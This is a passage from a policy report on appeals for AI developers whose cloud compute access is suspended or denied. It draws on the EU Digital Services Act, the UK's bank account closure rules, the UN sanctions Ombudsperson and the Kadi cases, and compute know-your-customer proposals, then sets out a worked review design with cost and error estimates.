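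*Shadowbanned on X*, a journal article about the case, recounts that X argued in court that Article 17 did not cover the restrictions on Mekić's account. The Amsterdam District Court ruled for Mekić in July 2024. DSA Observatory's *The DSA's first shadow banning case* describes the decision as apparently the first ruling on the duty to give reasons and the first award of damages under the DSA. Mekić used a simplified procedure limited to claims of up to €5,000, so it would be of little use to a developer that had lost a training run.

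A host can also nominally comply by issuing a statement that explains very little. GFF, a German civil rights organization, has complained to the Irish regulator that YouTube systematically fails to give adequate reasons.

### A suspected training run

Suppose the startup in Lyon is training a model on genetic data, and its provider suspends the account because it suspects that the model could help someone design a dangerous virus. Whether Article 17 protects the startup depends on the exact ground for the suspension:

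| Provider's ground | Does Article 17 apply? |
|---|---|
| The startup stored illegal files | Yes |
| Its code or data violates a ban on weapons research in the provider's terms | Probably |
| Its chips have been busy for weeks in a suspicious pattern | Doubtful |
| A sanctioned company may own it | Probably not |
| It has not paid its bills | No |
| None, because the provider is ending the contract for convenience | Probably not |

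These answers are interpretations of the text, since no court appears to have applied Article 17 to rented AI chips. The suspicious pattern is perhaps the most likely case, because providers can usually see how much a customer computes but not what its code does. It is also the hardest, because a provider could argue that a usage pattern isn't "information provided by" the customer. The startup could answer that the chips only follow its instructions, so an objection to the training run is an objection to information the startup provided.

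The provider might also argue that renting out chips is computing, not storage, and so isn't hosting. The DSA leaves such questions to a case-by-case assessment of what the service technically does. The argument seems weak for an ordinary cloud account, which holds the customer's data, code and saved weights. It would be stronger for a company that rents out bare machines to customers who keep their files elsewhere.

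Even if Article 17 applies, the startup gets an explanation but no right to an appeal outside the courts. The DSA's appeal rights, in Articles 20 and 21, bind only online platforms, meaning hosts that also spread their customers' information to the public, as social networks do. Under the DSA's preamble, a cloud service doesn't become a platform merely by acting as infrastructure for someone else's website or app. Article 20 lets a platform's users complain to the company free of charge for at least six months, and software alone may not decide the complaint. Article 21 lets them take the dispute to a certified outside body.

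A website where developers publish finished models for anyone to download is probably an online platform, and it has to offer both kinds of appeal unless a small company runs it. The startup could therefore have a stronger right to contest the removal of its finished model than the loss of access to the chips it needs to train one.

Cloud providers must publish a report on their content moderation every year, unless they are small. It must include indicators of how accurate their automated tools are, the number of complaints they received and the number of decisions they reversed. These reports could help test Google's description of mistaken suspensions as "extremely rare", but only for suspensions that concern content.

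### How often platforms reverse their decisions

Platforms reverse many of their decisions when users complain. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), they reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up figures from the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and found that the platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints.

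These percentages don't measure how often platforms are wrong. Users who know they broke the rules have less reason to complain, which pushes the rate up, while many wrongly punished users never complain. The rate also varies between companies, from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online retailer SHEIN. Anthropic's was lower still, at about 3% of appealed bans in late 2025. Some of this variation must come from what the companies moderate and how they count complaints. A company could also have a low rate because it makes few mistakes or because it rarely admits them.

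Outside dispute bodies rule against platforms more often. By Maynard's count, platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes these bodies decided in the second half of 2025. But users filed only about one outside dispute for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided internally, so those who filed one were probably unusually determined and may have had unusually good cases.

Many of these victories also came by default. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) separates its decisions by whether the platform sent the disputed content. If the content doesn't arrive within 30 days, the center may decide for the user without seeing it. From April 2025 to March 2026 its results were as follows:

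| Type of decision | Number | Against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions, including defaults | 10,285 | 88% |
| All decisions after seeing the content | 2,907 | 59% |
| Complaints that a platform left harmful content up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Removed posts | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspended accounts | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The last three rows count only decisions the center made after seeing the content. Suspended accounts are the closest comparison to a developer losing its cloud account, and they have the lowest reversal rate and the least data. The center received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but in most of them the platform was unable or unwilling to send the post that had led to the suspension. An outside body reviewing denials of compute would have the same problem if providers refused to hand over their usage records.

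Winning by default may not get the account back either, because the decisions are not binding. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. The final outcome matched its recommendation in almost 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of Meta cases. Some of the paper's authors work for User Rights, which has an interest in showing that outside review is worthwhile, but the low Meta figure does little to support that case.

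The outside bodies are also slow by the standards of a training run. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, and the law allows 90, or up to 180 for very complex disputes. User Rights often gets a faster result by passing the user's explanation to the platform at the start. According to Eder and colleagues, the platform corrected its decision at that stage in 35.8% of completed cases. A cloud provider could get much of this benefit without an outside body by reading the customer's explanation promptly.

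### Ninety days' notice for a UK bank account

The UK rule followed a public argument about banks closing customers' accounts without a clear explanation. TLT's *UK strengthen protections against debanking* traces it to several high-profile closures. In the best-known case, the private bank Coutts decided to close the account of the politician Nigel Farage. In 2023 Farage used data protection law to obtain an internal file showing that the bank had discussed his political views. A company could not have done the same, because only individuals have the right to request such a file.

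The Treasury reviewed the law on payment services that year and found it inadequate. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025) notes that some customers got less than the usual two months' notice, and that the payment regulations did not require banks to give reasons. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks' treatment of customers, published its own review of account closures in September 2023, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

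*The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (HM Treasury, 2025) require banks to give customers 90 days' notice before closing an account, along with an explanation "sufficiently detailed and specific" for them to understand the decision. Banks must also tell customers how to complain. Electronic money firms and online payment processors have the same duties (DLA Piper, *Terminating payment services*, 2025). The new rules apply to open-ended contracts made on or after April 28, 2026. Customers with older contracts keep the two-month notice period and have no new right to reasons.

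The exceptions fall into two groups. In some cases, the bank can close the account without any notice or explanation:

- it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used, or will use, its service in connection with a serious crime;
- it cannot complete the identity checks that money laundering law requires;
- the FCA or a minister requires the closure.

The bank can skip the 90 days' notice, but must still explain its decision without delay, if a customer criminally harasses or threatens its staff, or gave it false information without which it would not have opened the account.

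Banks can also agree with larger business customers to leave the rule out of the contract. They can't do this with consumers, charities or micro-enterprises, which have fewer than ten employees. An AI startup with 20 employees might therefore have given up the protection when it opened its account.

A customer who disagrees with a closure can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for customers and open to many small businesses. The ombudsman can award compensation up to a limit and tell the bank how to put things right. If the customer accepts the ombudsman's decision, it binds the bank, whereas a platform can ignore the decision of an outside dispute body under the DSA.

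It is too early to tell whether banks will write useful explanations, since the rule covers only contracts made in the past seven months. The Treasury expects the rule to cost payment firms £76.1 million over ten years. It did not quantify the benefits and predicted a "minor to negligible" boost to economic confidence. But £7.6 million a year is small for an entire industry, and a business could benefit greatly if having time to find another bank allows it to keep trading.

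### Reasons and secrecy

Banks sometimes have a legal duty to keep quiet. They must report suspected money laundering to the authorities, and under UK law it is a crime, known as "tipping off", to reveal such a report if doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation. If a bank wrote that it was closing an account because of three transfers from a company in Cyprus, a launderer would know which records to destroy.

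The UK rule mostly settles this conflict in favor of secrecy. The exception for suspected serious crime removes the duty to send any notice. If no exception applies but another law conflicts with the rule, that law prevails only "to the extent of the conflict", so a bank barred from revealing its reason might still have to give 90 days' notice.

The Treasury widened the exception for crime after consulting the industry. Its March 2024 draft required a reasonable belief that a crime was involved, but financial firms objected that this was too hard to show. The final version requires only "reasonable grounds to suspect". The change makes sense for banks, which have to report customers on suspicion and would otherwise have to keep serving them until they had grounds for belief. But the lower standard also means that more innocent customers will lose the right to an explanation.

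The rule doesn't require the bank to give its reasons later, even if the police clear the customer. The secrecy may also work less well than intended, because once banks explain most closures, an unexplained one suggests that the bank suspects a crime. A launderer can work this out, while an innocent business still doesn't know which transaction to explain. The ombudsman can reduce this unfairness somewhat by taking the bank's evidence in confidence and checking whether the bank acted fairly.

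The DSA deals with the conflict less clearly. Article 18 requires a host to tell the authorities promptly if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Article 17 makes no exception for such cases. If the provider in Lyon believed its customer was building a biological weapon, it would have to alert the police and, assuming Article 17 applied, also tell the startup why it was suspending the account. The DSA expressly allows delayed notice when an authority has ordered the host to act, but not when the host acts on its own suspicion.

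Article 17 requires reasons to be only as specific as is "reasonably possible under the given circumstances", so the provider's best option may be a carefully worded letter. The provider could write that the startup's files appear to violate its ban on dangerous biological research, without naming the files or describing how it found them. An innocent startup could respond by explaining its project, while a guilty one would learn little more than the suspension had already revealed.

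Cloud providers also have less legal reason than banks to withhold an explanation. The UK's tipping-off offense applies mainly to banks and other firms covered by money laundering law, though a separate offense can apply to anyone who prejudices certain investigations. A provider that refuses to explain a suspension is usually protecting its detection methods or avoiding an argument rather than obeying a secrecy law.

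### What compute providers could borrow

The UK rule's provision for customers who harass bank staff would transfer best to compute. It lets the firm act at once but requires it to explain itself without delay. A cloud provider could stop a suspicious training run and send the developer its reasons the same day. The full notice period would suit closures for commercial reasons, for which AWS currently gives 30 days' notice.

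The rule would need some changes. It covers only open-ended contracts, but large AI developers often reserve chips for a fixed period of a year or more. Banks can also agree with all but their smallest customers that the rule won't apply. If compute providers could do the same, most AI developers would probably lose its protection through the providers' standard terms. The exception for suspected crime would also need tighter limits, because it would often cover developers accused of building something dangerous.

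Enforcement is much harder to transfer from banking to cloud computing. Banks need a license, and their supervisor, the FCA, can check their closure letters and punish them for bad ones. Most compute providers need no license to rent out chips, and no regulator or ombudsman examines how they treat the customers they cut off. The EU's national regulators come closest, but they can police cloud suspensions only under the DSA's rules on content. Without a supervisor, a developer who received a vague letter would have to sue.

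Supervision can also make firms more cautious. Regulators fine banks heavily for handling criminals' money, which is one reason banks close accounts that merely look risky. A compute regulator would have to examine the customers providers reject as well as those they accept, or it would probably make overcompliance worse.

Neither law would have helped the startup in Singapore that a Malaysian data center turned away, even if both had applied there. Article 17 protects people who already use a service, and the UK's 90-day rule protects those who already have a contract, so neither gives a developer refused at the outset a right to know why. The UK regulations do improve the explanations for some refused applications, but only for consumers who want a basic bank account.

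## An appeal for denied compute customers: the UN Ombudsperson and a worked design

The startup in Singapore had nowhere to take its case because no official had the job of checking who owned it. People on a United Nations sanctions list had a similar problem until 2009, when the Security Council created an independent official, the Ombudsperson, to review requests for removal. The list covers people and organizations that the UN links to Al-Qaida or ISIL (Islamic State). A committee of the Council's 15 members decides who is on it, and every UN member country must freeze the assets of those listed. The Ombudsperson's office is probably the closest existing model for an appeal against a denial of compute that depends on secret evidence.

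### Kadi and the creation of the Ombudsperson

Lawsuits by Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, did much to bring about the office of the Ombudsperson. The committee listed Kadi in October 2001 for allegedly financing terrorism, and the European Union froze his assets within days. Nobody showed him any evidence. A lower EU court held in 2005 that it could hardly review the freeze, because the EU was carrying out a Security Council decision.

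The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, reversed that ruling in September 2008. It held that EU laws must respect fundamental rights even when they implement UN decisions, and that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to be heard, to effective court review and to property. The judges accepted that a warning before the freeze would have let him move his money, but held that the EU should have told him its reasons at the time of the freeze or as soon as possible afterwards. The EU then sent him a summary of the UN committee's reasons, considered his reply and kept him on its own list.

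Kadi sued again and won in the lower court in 2010 and in the Court of Justice in July 2013. The 2013 judgment requires the EU, if a listed person sues, to support at least one of its reasons for listing them with evidence. If the evidence is secret, the judges can read it and decide how much the person may learn. The EU had produced no evidence against Kadi. The UN committee had already removed him from its list in October 2012, 11 years after adding him, following a review by the Ombudsperson.

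After the first judgment, UN law still required European governments to freeze the assets of people whom EU courts might protect. The Security Council created the Ombudsperson 15 months after that judgment. At first the Ombudsperson could only present the arguments to the committee, and the lower EU court found in 2010 that this was no substitute for a court. In June 2011 the Security Council let the Ombudsperson make recommendations that the committee cannot easily reject.

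### How a petition proceeds

A listed person or organization can petition the Ombudsperson directly, with or without a lawyer. The review has four stages:

1. The Ombudsperson asks governments for information and evidence. This takes four months, or six with an extension.
2. The Ombudsperson questions the petitioner, in person if possible, over the next two to four months.
3. The Ombudsperson sends the committee a report that analyzes the evidence and recommends either removal or continued listing.
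4. The committee discusses the report and decides.

The Ombudsperson asks whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today, not whether the committee's original decision was right. Some of the evidence is secret, and the Ombudsperson has 22 agreements or arrangements with governments on access to it, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024). Petitioners used to receive only a summary of the information after the decision. Since June 2024 they have been entitled to the report itself, redacted only for security reasons, whether they win or lose.

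If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off the list 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 members agree to keep it on. If they don't all agree, any member can refer the matter to the Security Council, which needs nine votes and no veto to keep the listing. As of May 2024 the committee had never overturned a recommendation, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's website. If the Ombudsperson recommends continued listing, the name stays on. OAG-ATA's *Procedures for Delisting* (2020), a guide published in the Bahamas, notes that a government can still ask the committee to remove someone at any time.

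On the UN list, one government's vote can stop the committee from rejecting the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone. The Entity List has almost the opposite rule, under which one department's vote can block a removal that the others support.

The review is slow. The Ombudsperson's 2024 report and the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025) together list five decisions between July 2024 and March 2025:

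| Case | Sent to the committee | Decision | Outcome | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | May 26, 2023 | July 5, 2024 | Still listed | 406 |
| 107, Yassine Chekkouri | June 23, 2023 | August 23, 2024 | Removed | 427 |
| 108 | September 21, 2023 | October 7, 2024 | Still listed | 382 |
| 109, Lionel Dumont | December 28, 2023 | February 21, 2025 | Removed | 421 |
| 111 | February 12, 2024 | March 7, 2025 | Still listed | 389 |

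The two successful petitioners waited longest. The committee refused the other three on the day the Ombudsperson presented the report, while Dumont's removal came exactly 60 days after the presentation. Those 60 days give governments time to object, but they also delay removal for people whom an independent reviewer has already cleared.

### Whether independent review changed outcomes

By March 28, 2025, the Ombudsperson had accepted 112 petitions. The committee had decided 105 of them after a full review, granting 72 (69%) and refusing 33. These decisions took 67 people and 28 organizations off the list. The committee also removed four people before the Ombudsperson had finished, perhaps because a petition leads governments to reexamine old files.

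Petitioners' success rate has fallen. By February 2018, the committee had granted 57 requests and refused 17, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Update of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2018). It granted 15 of the next 31. The committee may have removed most of the weakest listings in the early years, leaving later petitioners with harder cases.

Like the platforms' reversal rates, this 69% doesn't measure how many of the original decisions were mistakes. Some petitioners probably had supported terrorists and had since stopped. The committee might also have removed some petitioners without an Ombudsperson. A comparison with other UN sanctions lists could help estimate the Ombudsperson's effect, since petitioners on those lists have to use the Focal Point for De-listing (*2023 informal report of the Focal Point for De-listing*). The Focal Point passes requests on to governments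 and makes no recommendation of its own. But the comparison would be rough, because the lists cover such different people.

Still, the review probably did change many outcomes, because the committee could have removed any of these people before they petitioned and had not. Richard Malanjum, a former Malaysian chief justice who was then the Ombudsperson, gave a plausible reason in 2024. Governments list people without having heard from them. Once the petitioner has explained the facts, the same evidence may turn out never to have shown a sufficient link to terrorism. An AI developer flagged for its ownership records or usage patterns is in much the same position, because nobody has yet asked it about them.

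The office is less independent than its record suggests. Malanjum worked as a consultant, and his contract depended on budget approval. In a speech published by the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2023), he complained that he had no managerial authority over the UN staff who supported him. He later reported some improvement but not full autonomy. A UN cash shortage forced him to cancel one petitioner's interview and extend the case by two months, and slow translation delayed other cases. He resigned in March 2025, effective that October.

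The review also depends on a committee of governments that often disagree. In August 2026 the Security Council had still not agreed on who would lead its sanctions committees that year, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026). Some petitions can still be decided without a chair, as the ISIL and Al-Qaida committee decided two cases in early 2025 while waiting for a new one. But a reviewer of compute denials should not depend on governments resolving unrelated disputes.

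### What the compute proposals offer a wrongly denied customer

Researchers who want cloud providers to help control dangerous AI have written much more about finding suspicious customers than about correcting mistakes. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that US providers identify any customer using as much compute as it took to train GPT-4, a leading model at the time. Providers would check who owns the customer and what it wants the compute for, and report high-risk customers to the government. The government could then require providers to deny those customers access.

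Their possible signs of high risk include:

- a place on the Entity List or SDN List;
- directors or senior managers with current posts at research institutions in a "country of concern";
- internet addresses in such a country, or large amounts of data going to or from it;
- unclear sources of funding;
- an order for much more compute than today's leading models typically need.

Most of these signs have common innocent explanations. AI researchers often hold posts in two countries, and a developer that wants to build a better model than its competitors may well order more compute than they used. Egan and Heim treat the signs as grounds for a report to the government, not for automatic refusal, and they oppose a blanket ban on Chinese customers. But a provider worried about penalties might refuse a customer instead of filing a report and continuing service.

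Egan and Heim propose no appeal. The closest they come is letting a customer with unclear funding explain where its money comes from before it loses access. They also suggest that providers record whom they deny, to help investigators and to show that the provider followed the rules. If a refused developer had a right to see its own entry in those records, it would know what to rebut. A regulator could use the full set to count how often each warning sign wrongly flagged a company.

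Two parts of the proposal could make a mistake worse. First, providers would share customer information so that nobody could evade the threshold by splitting a project among several providers. If one provider wrongly flagged a developer, the others might refuse it too. Second, a customer that reached the threshold before completing the checks would lose access, possibly in the middle of a training run. Egan and Heim propose reducing that risk with warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. They also expect most customers this large to negotiate their orders in advance, which leaves time for checks before training starts.

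Heim and colleagues would give providers a larger role, but the summary of their scheme doesn't include an appeal either. They do discuss "confidential computing", which, with more research, might let a customer prove facts about a training run, such as what kind of data went into it, without showing anyone the data. They present this as a way to verify that customers follow the rules. In an appeal, an innocent developer could use the same proof to clear itself without revealing its trade secrets to a cloud company that may also be a competitor.

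Egan and Heim prefer controlling cloud access over controlling chip exports, partly because a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time, while nobody can take back an exported chip. A provider can therefore also restore a customer's access on a trial basis and cut it off again if granting the appeal turns out to have been a mistake.

### A hundred wrong flags for eighteen right ones

Even an accurate screening system will flag mostly innocent customers if very few customers are dangerous. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, of whom 20 are dangerous. Its screening catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

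20 × 90% = 18 correct flags

9,980 × 1% ≈ 100 wrong flags

About 85% of the flagged customers are innocent, and the provider missed two dangerous ones. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how many compute customers are dangerous. If the provider could reduce its rate of wrong flags to 0.1%, it would flag only about ten innocent customers, which would do more good than any appeal. To do that, though, it would probably need to know much more about what its customers are doing.

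How much harm the wrong flags cause depends mainly on how long they last. Assume that each innocent customer loses $50,000 a day, roughly what it costs to rent 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each. Google aims to answer appeals in two business days, while Sandvine needed about eight months, or 240 days, to get off the Entity List:

| | Corrected in 2 days | Corrected in 240 days |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per innocent customer | $100,000 | $12 million |
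| Loss for all 100 | $10 million | $1.2 billion |

Quick correction therefore saves about $1.19 billion. The true average loss could be much lower, because most cloud customers are small. If it were $5,000 a day, the saving would be $119 million. The loss could also be higher for a startup that goes bankrupt in the third month.

An appeal can also readmit dangerous customers. If all 18 of those correctly flagged appeal and the reviewer wrongly clears 5% of them, about one gets back in. Three dangerous customers would then have access instead of two. If the alternative is to leave everyone suspended for 240 days, quick review is worth this risk only if the expected harm from a readmitted customer is below about $1.3 billion:

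$1.19 billion ÷ 0.9 ≈ $1.3 billion

A customer who used stolen credit cards to mine cryptocurrency would fall far below that figure. A customer with a 1% chance of causing a pandemic that cost $10 trillion would far exceed it, with an expected harm of $100 billion.

This comparison somewhat overstates the added risk of quick review, because slow reviewers make mistakes too. If an eight-month review would wrongly clear 4% of dangerous customers and a two-day review 5%, the quicker review would readmit only about 0.2 additional dangerous customers, and the break-even point would rise to about $6.6 billion. That would still not justify a two-day review of a suspected bioweapon developer. A sensible procedure would decide most cases quickly, but in the most dangerous ones restore only harmless services until a more careful review is complete.

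### A worked design

The design below has five parts. The UN's procedure and the cases in earlier sections support some of them, but much of the design is inference because nobody appears to have tried all five together for customers denied compute.

| Part | What the provider or reviewer does | Support from existing practice | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of reasons | The provider states the disputed facts on the day it restricts access | The Kadi judgments, the UN's redacted reports and the EU's hosting rules | Applying this to ownership checks and usage patterns |
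| Data export | The provider lets the customer download its files, or preserves any that are allegedly stolen or dangerous | Anthropic lets banned individuals export their data | A right to this for every suspended compute customer |
| Limited service | The customer keeps its existing model running but cannot start large new training runs | OFAC can license particular transactions with listed parties | Almost all of it |
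| Deadline | The provider answers in 2 business days and an outside reviewer in 14 days | The UN sets a time limit for each stage, and Google has a two-day target | The 14 days, and what happens if someone misses the deadline |
| Cleared reviewer | An independent person reads the secret evidence and decides | The UN Ombudsperson's agreements with governments | Power over private providers' decisions |

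A hypothetical company in Toronto designs proteins for new medicines. It has rented 200 chips from an American provider for two years and now wants 3,000. Its chief scientist has a visiting post at an institute in Shanghai. The provider's software flags the order soon after the larger training run begins.

On the first day, the provider saves a copy of the model's weights and pauses the run. It tells the company that the order is unusually large for a customer of its size and that a senior employee has a research post in a country of concern. It does not reveal the order size that triggers a check. The company's older model keeps serving customers on the original 200 chips, which avoids a restart like Railway's, where recovery took about eight hours.

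An employee who had no part in the original decision reads the company's reply within two business days. The company might send its contract with the drug maker paying for the new model, along with a letter from the institute describing the visiting post, and in many cases these documents would be enough.

But perhaps a US agency has told the provider in confidence that the chief scientist once worked on a Chinese military program. The provider can't check this, so it sends the file to the outside reviewer, who has a security clearance and reads the agency's report. The reviewer asks the scientist for a full employment history, a routine request that reveals little about the report. The history shows that the scientist was a student in Montreal at the time and that the report is about someone else with the same name. The company regains access to its chips by day 14 and receives a redacted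 decision. Every provider that received the original warning also receives the correction.

The government would need some way to overrule the reviewer, because the reviewer could make a catastrophic mistake. The UN's rule suggests making this possible but difficult. For example, a cabinet secretary could overrule the reviewer within seven days by signing a statement of reasons, and report the number of overruled decisions to Congress each year. If the government did nothing, the reviewer's decision would take effect. The seven days would delay only cases that involve a government's evidence, and limited service would continue in the meantime.

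Malanjum's complaints are a useful guide to what the reviewer's office needs: a fixed term, a budget that nobody can cut during a case, and authority over its own staff. He also worried about the staff's independence if an Ombudsperson left suddenly, because the office had no deputy. The compute reviewer should have a deputy, and the reviewer's office should be separate from BIS so that the agency that wrote the rule doesn't judge complaints about it.

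The same procedure should cover companies refused at the outset, or it would not help the startup in Singapore. Such a company has no files to export or service to continue, but it could get reasons for the refusal, and it could show other providers a finding that it has no Chinese parent. The reviewer probably should not force the data center to accept the company, because a business may have ordinary commercial reasons to refuse a customer. But if the reviewer clears an existing customer, the provider should have to restore service. The provider could still end the contract later with the usual notice.

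For customers on the SDN List, the design would work only if OFAC permitted it. OFAC could issue a general license allowing customers to download files while a petition is pending, with exceptions for dangerous material. The reviewer would most help a customer that merely shares a listed company's name, because the reviewer could make the provider reverse the mistake, which OFAC's hotline cannot do.

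### Delay, cost, coaching and liability

An appeal in this design does not delay action against a dangerous customer, because the provider can restrict access first and explain afterwards, as the Court of Justice allowed in Kadi's case. Security officials could more reasonably object to limited service than to delay, since a dangerous customer could misuse even its existing chips. The provider should therefore be able to cut off all service if those chips are part of the suspected harm, for instance if they are being used to attack a hospital. The customer would then have no service while it waits for the reviewer.

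Customers may worry instead that the reviewer will become as slow as the UN's. The Ombudsperson has to write to governments, travel to interviews and wait for translations into six languages. In the two cases completed between late March and late September 2024, seven countries never replied. A compute reviewer would usually need only the provider's records, the customer's explanation and one government's file, so 14 days is ambitious but not absurd. If all 100 innocent customers waited 14 days, they would lose $70 million in total. If the provider cleared half of them in two days, the total would fall to $40 million.

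The design also needs a consequence for the government missing its deadline to produce evidence. Automatic readmission could be dangerous, but an indefinite wait would make the deadline meaningless. The reviewer could allow one 14-day extension for a specific reason. After that, the customer would get normal service back under closer monitoring, unless a cabinet secretary formally overruled the reviewer. This would put pressure on the agency causing the delay.

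The cost should be manageable if the appeal covers only large or established customers. At $20,000 for each outside review, all 118 flagged customers in the example would cost about $2.4 million, far less than the losses from slow correction. Fraudsters could flood the office with appeals; Anthropic alone received about 52,000 appeals in six months. Requiring customers to verify their identity before appealing would discourage many fraudsters. The UN also restricts repeat petitions, and Malanjum returned one because it lacked the new information the rules require. A small fee on large compute contracts could pay for the reviewer without giving any provider control over the office.

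Giving reasons could help bad actors avoid detection, and banking provides some evidence of this. US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and Egan and Heim describe how customers split up their transactions to stay under the published threshold. A developer that learned exactly what triggered a flag could divide its training run among several accounts. The summary should therefore identify the fact in dispute but not the rule that detected it. An innocent customer who is told "You appear to be owned by a company in Hangzhou" would know which documents to send, while a guilty one would learn little that it didn't already know.

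This works less well for suspicious usage, where even a vague description might reveal how the provider detects it. The provider could then give its full reasons only to the reviewer, who would question the customer without disclosing them. The UK's rule on bank accounts also makes an exception for suspected crime, but it lets the bank stay silent without any outside check beforehand. Under this design, the reviewer would have to approve the secrecy and could lift it once an investigation ended. Some innocent customers would still lose because they didn't know what to say in their defense. A lawyer with a security clearance could help them, as the Ninth Circuit suggested in the Oregon charity's case, but few startups could find one within 14 days unless the reviewer's office kept a list.

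Providers will also ask who is liable if the reviewer clears a customer that later causes harm. Few would voluntarily readmit a customer if a mistake could end their access to American chips. Congress would need to protect a provider that disclosed everything it knew to the reviewer, followed the decision and kept monitoring the customer. This protection would not bind foreign governments, so a Malaysian data center could still face penalties at home. The protection also should not cover a provider that ignores new evidence after the review.

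Egan and Heim want regulators to impose substantial penalties on providers that deliberately break the rules. They point out that US banks largely ignored their reporting duties until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, after which reporting rose sharply. A regulator could protect customers the same way, by fining providers that fail to send reasons or to answer an appeal by its deadline.
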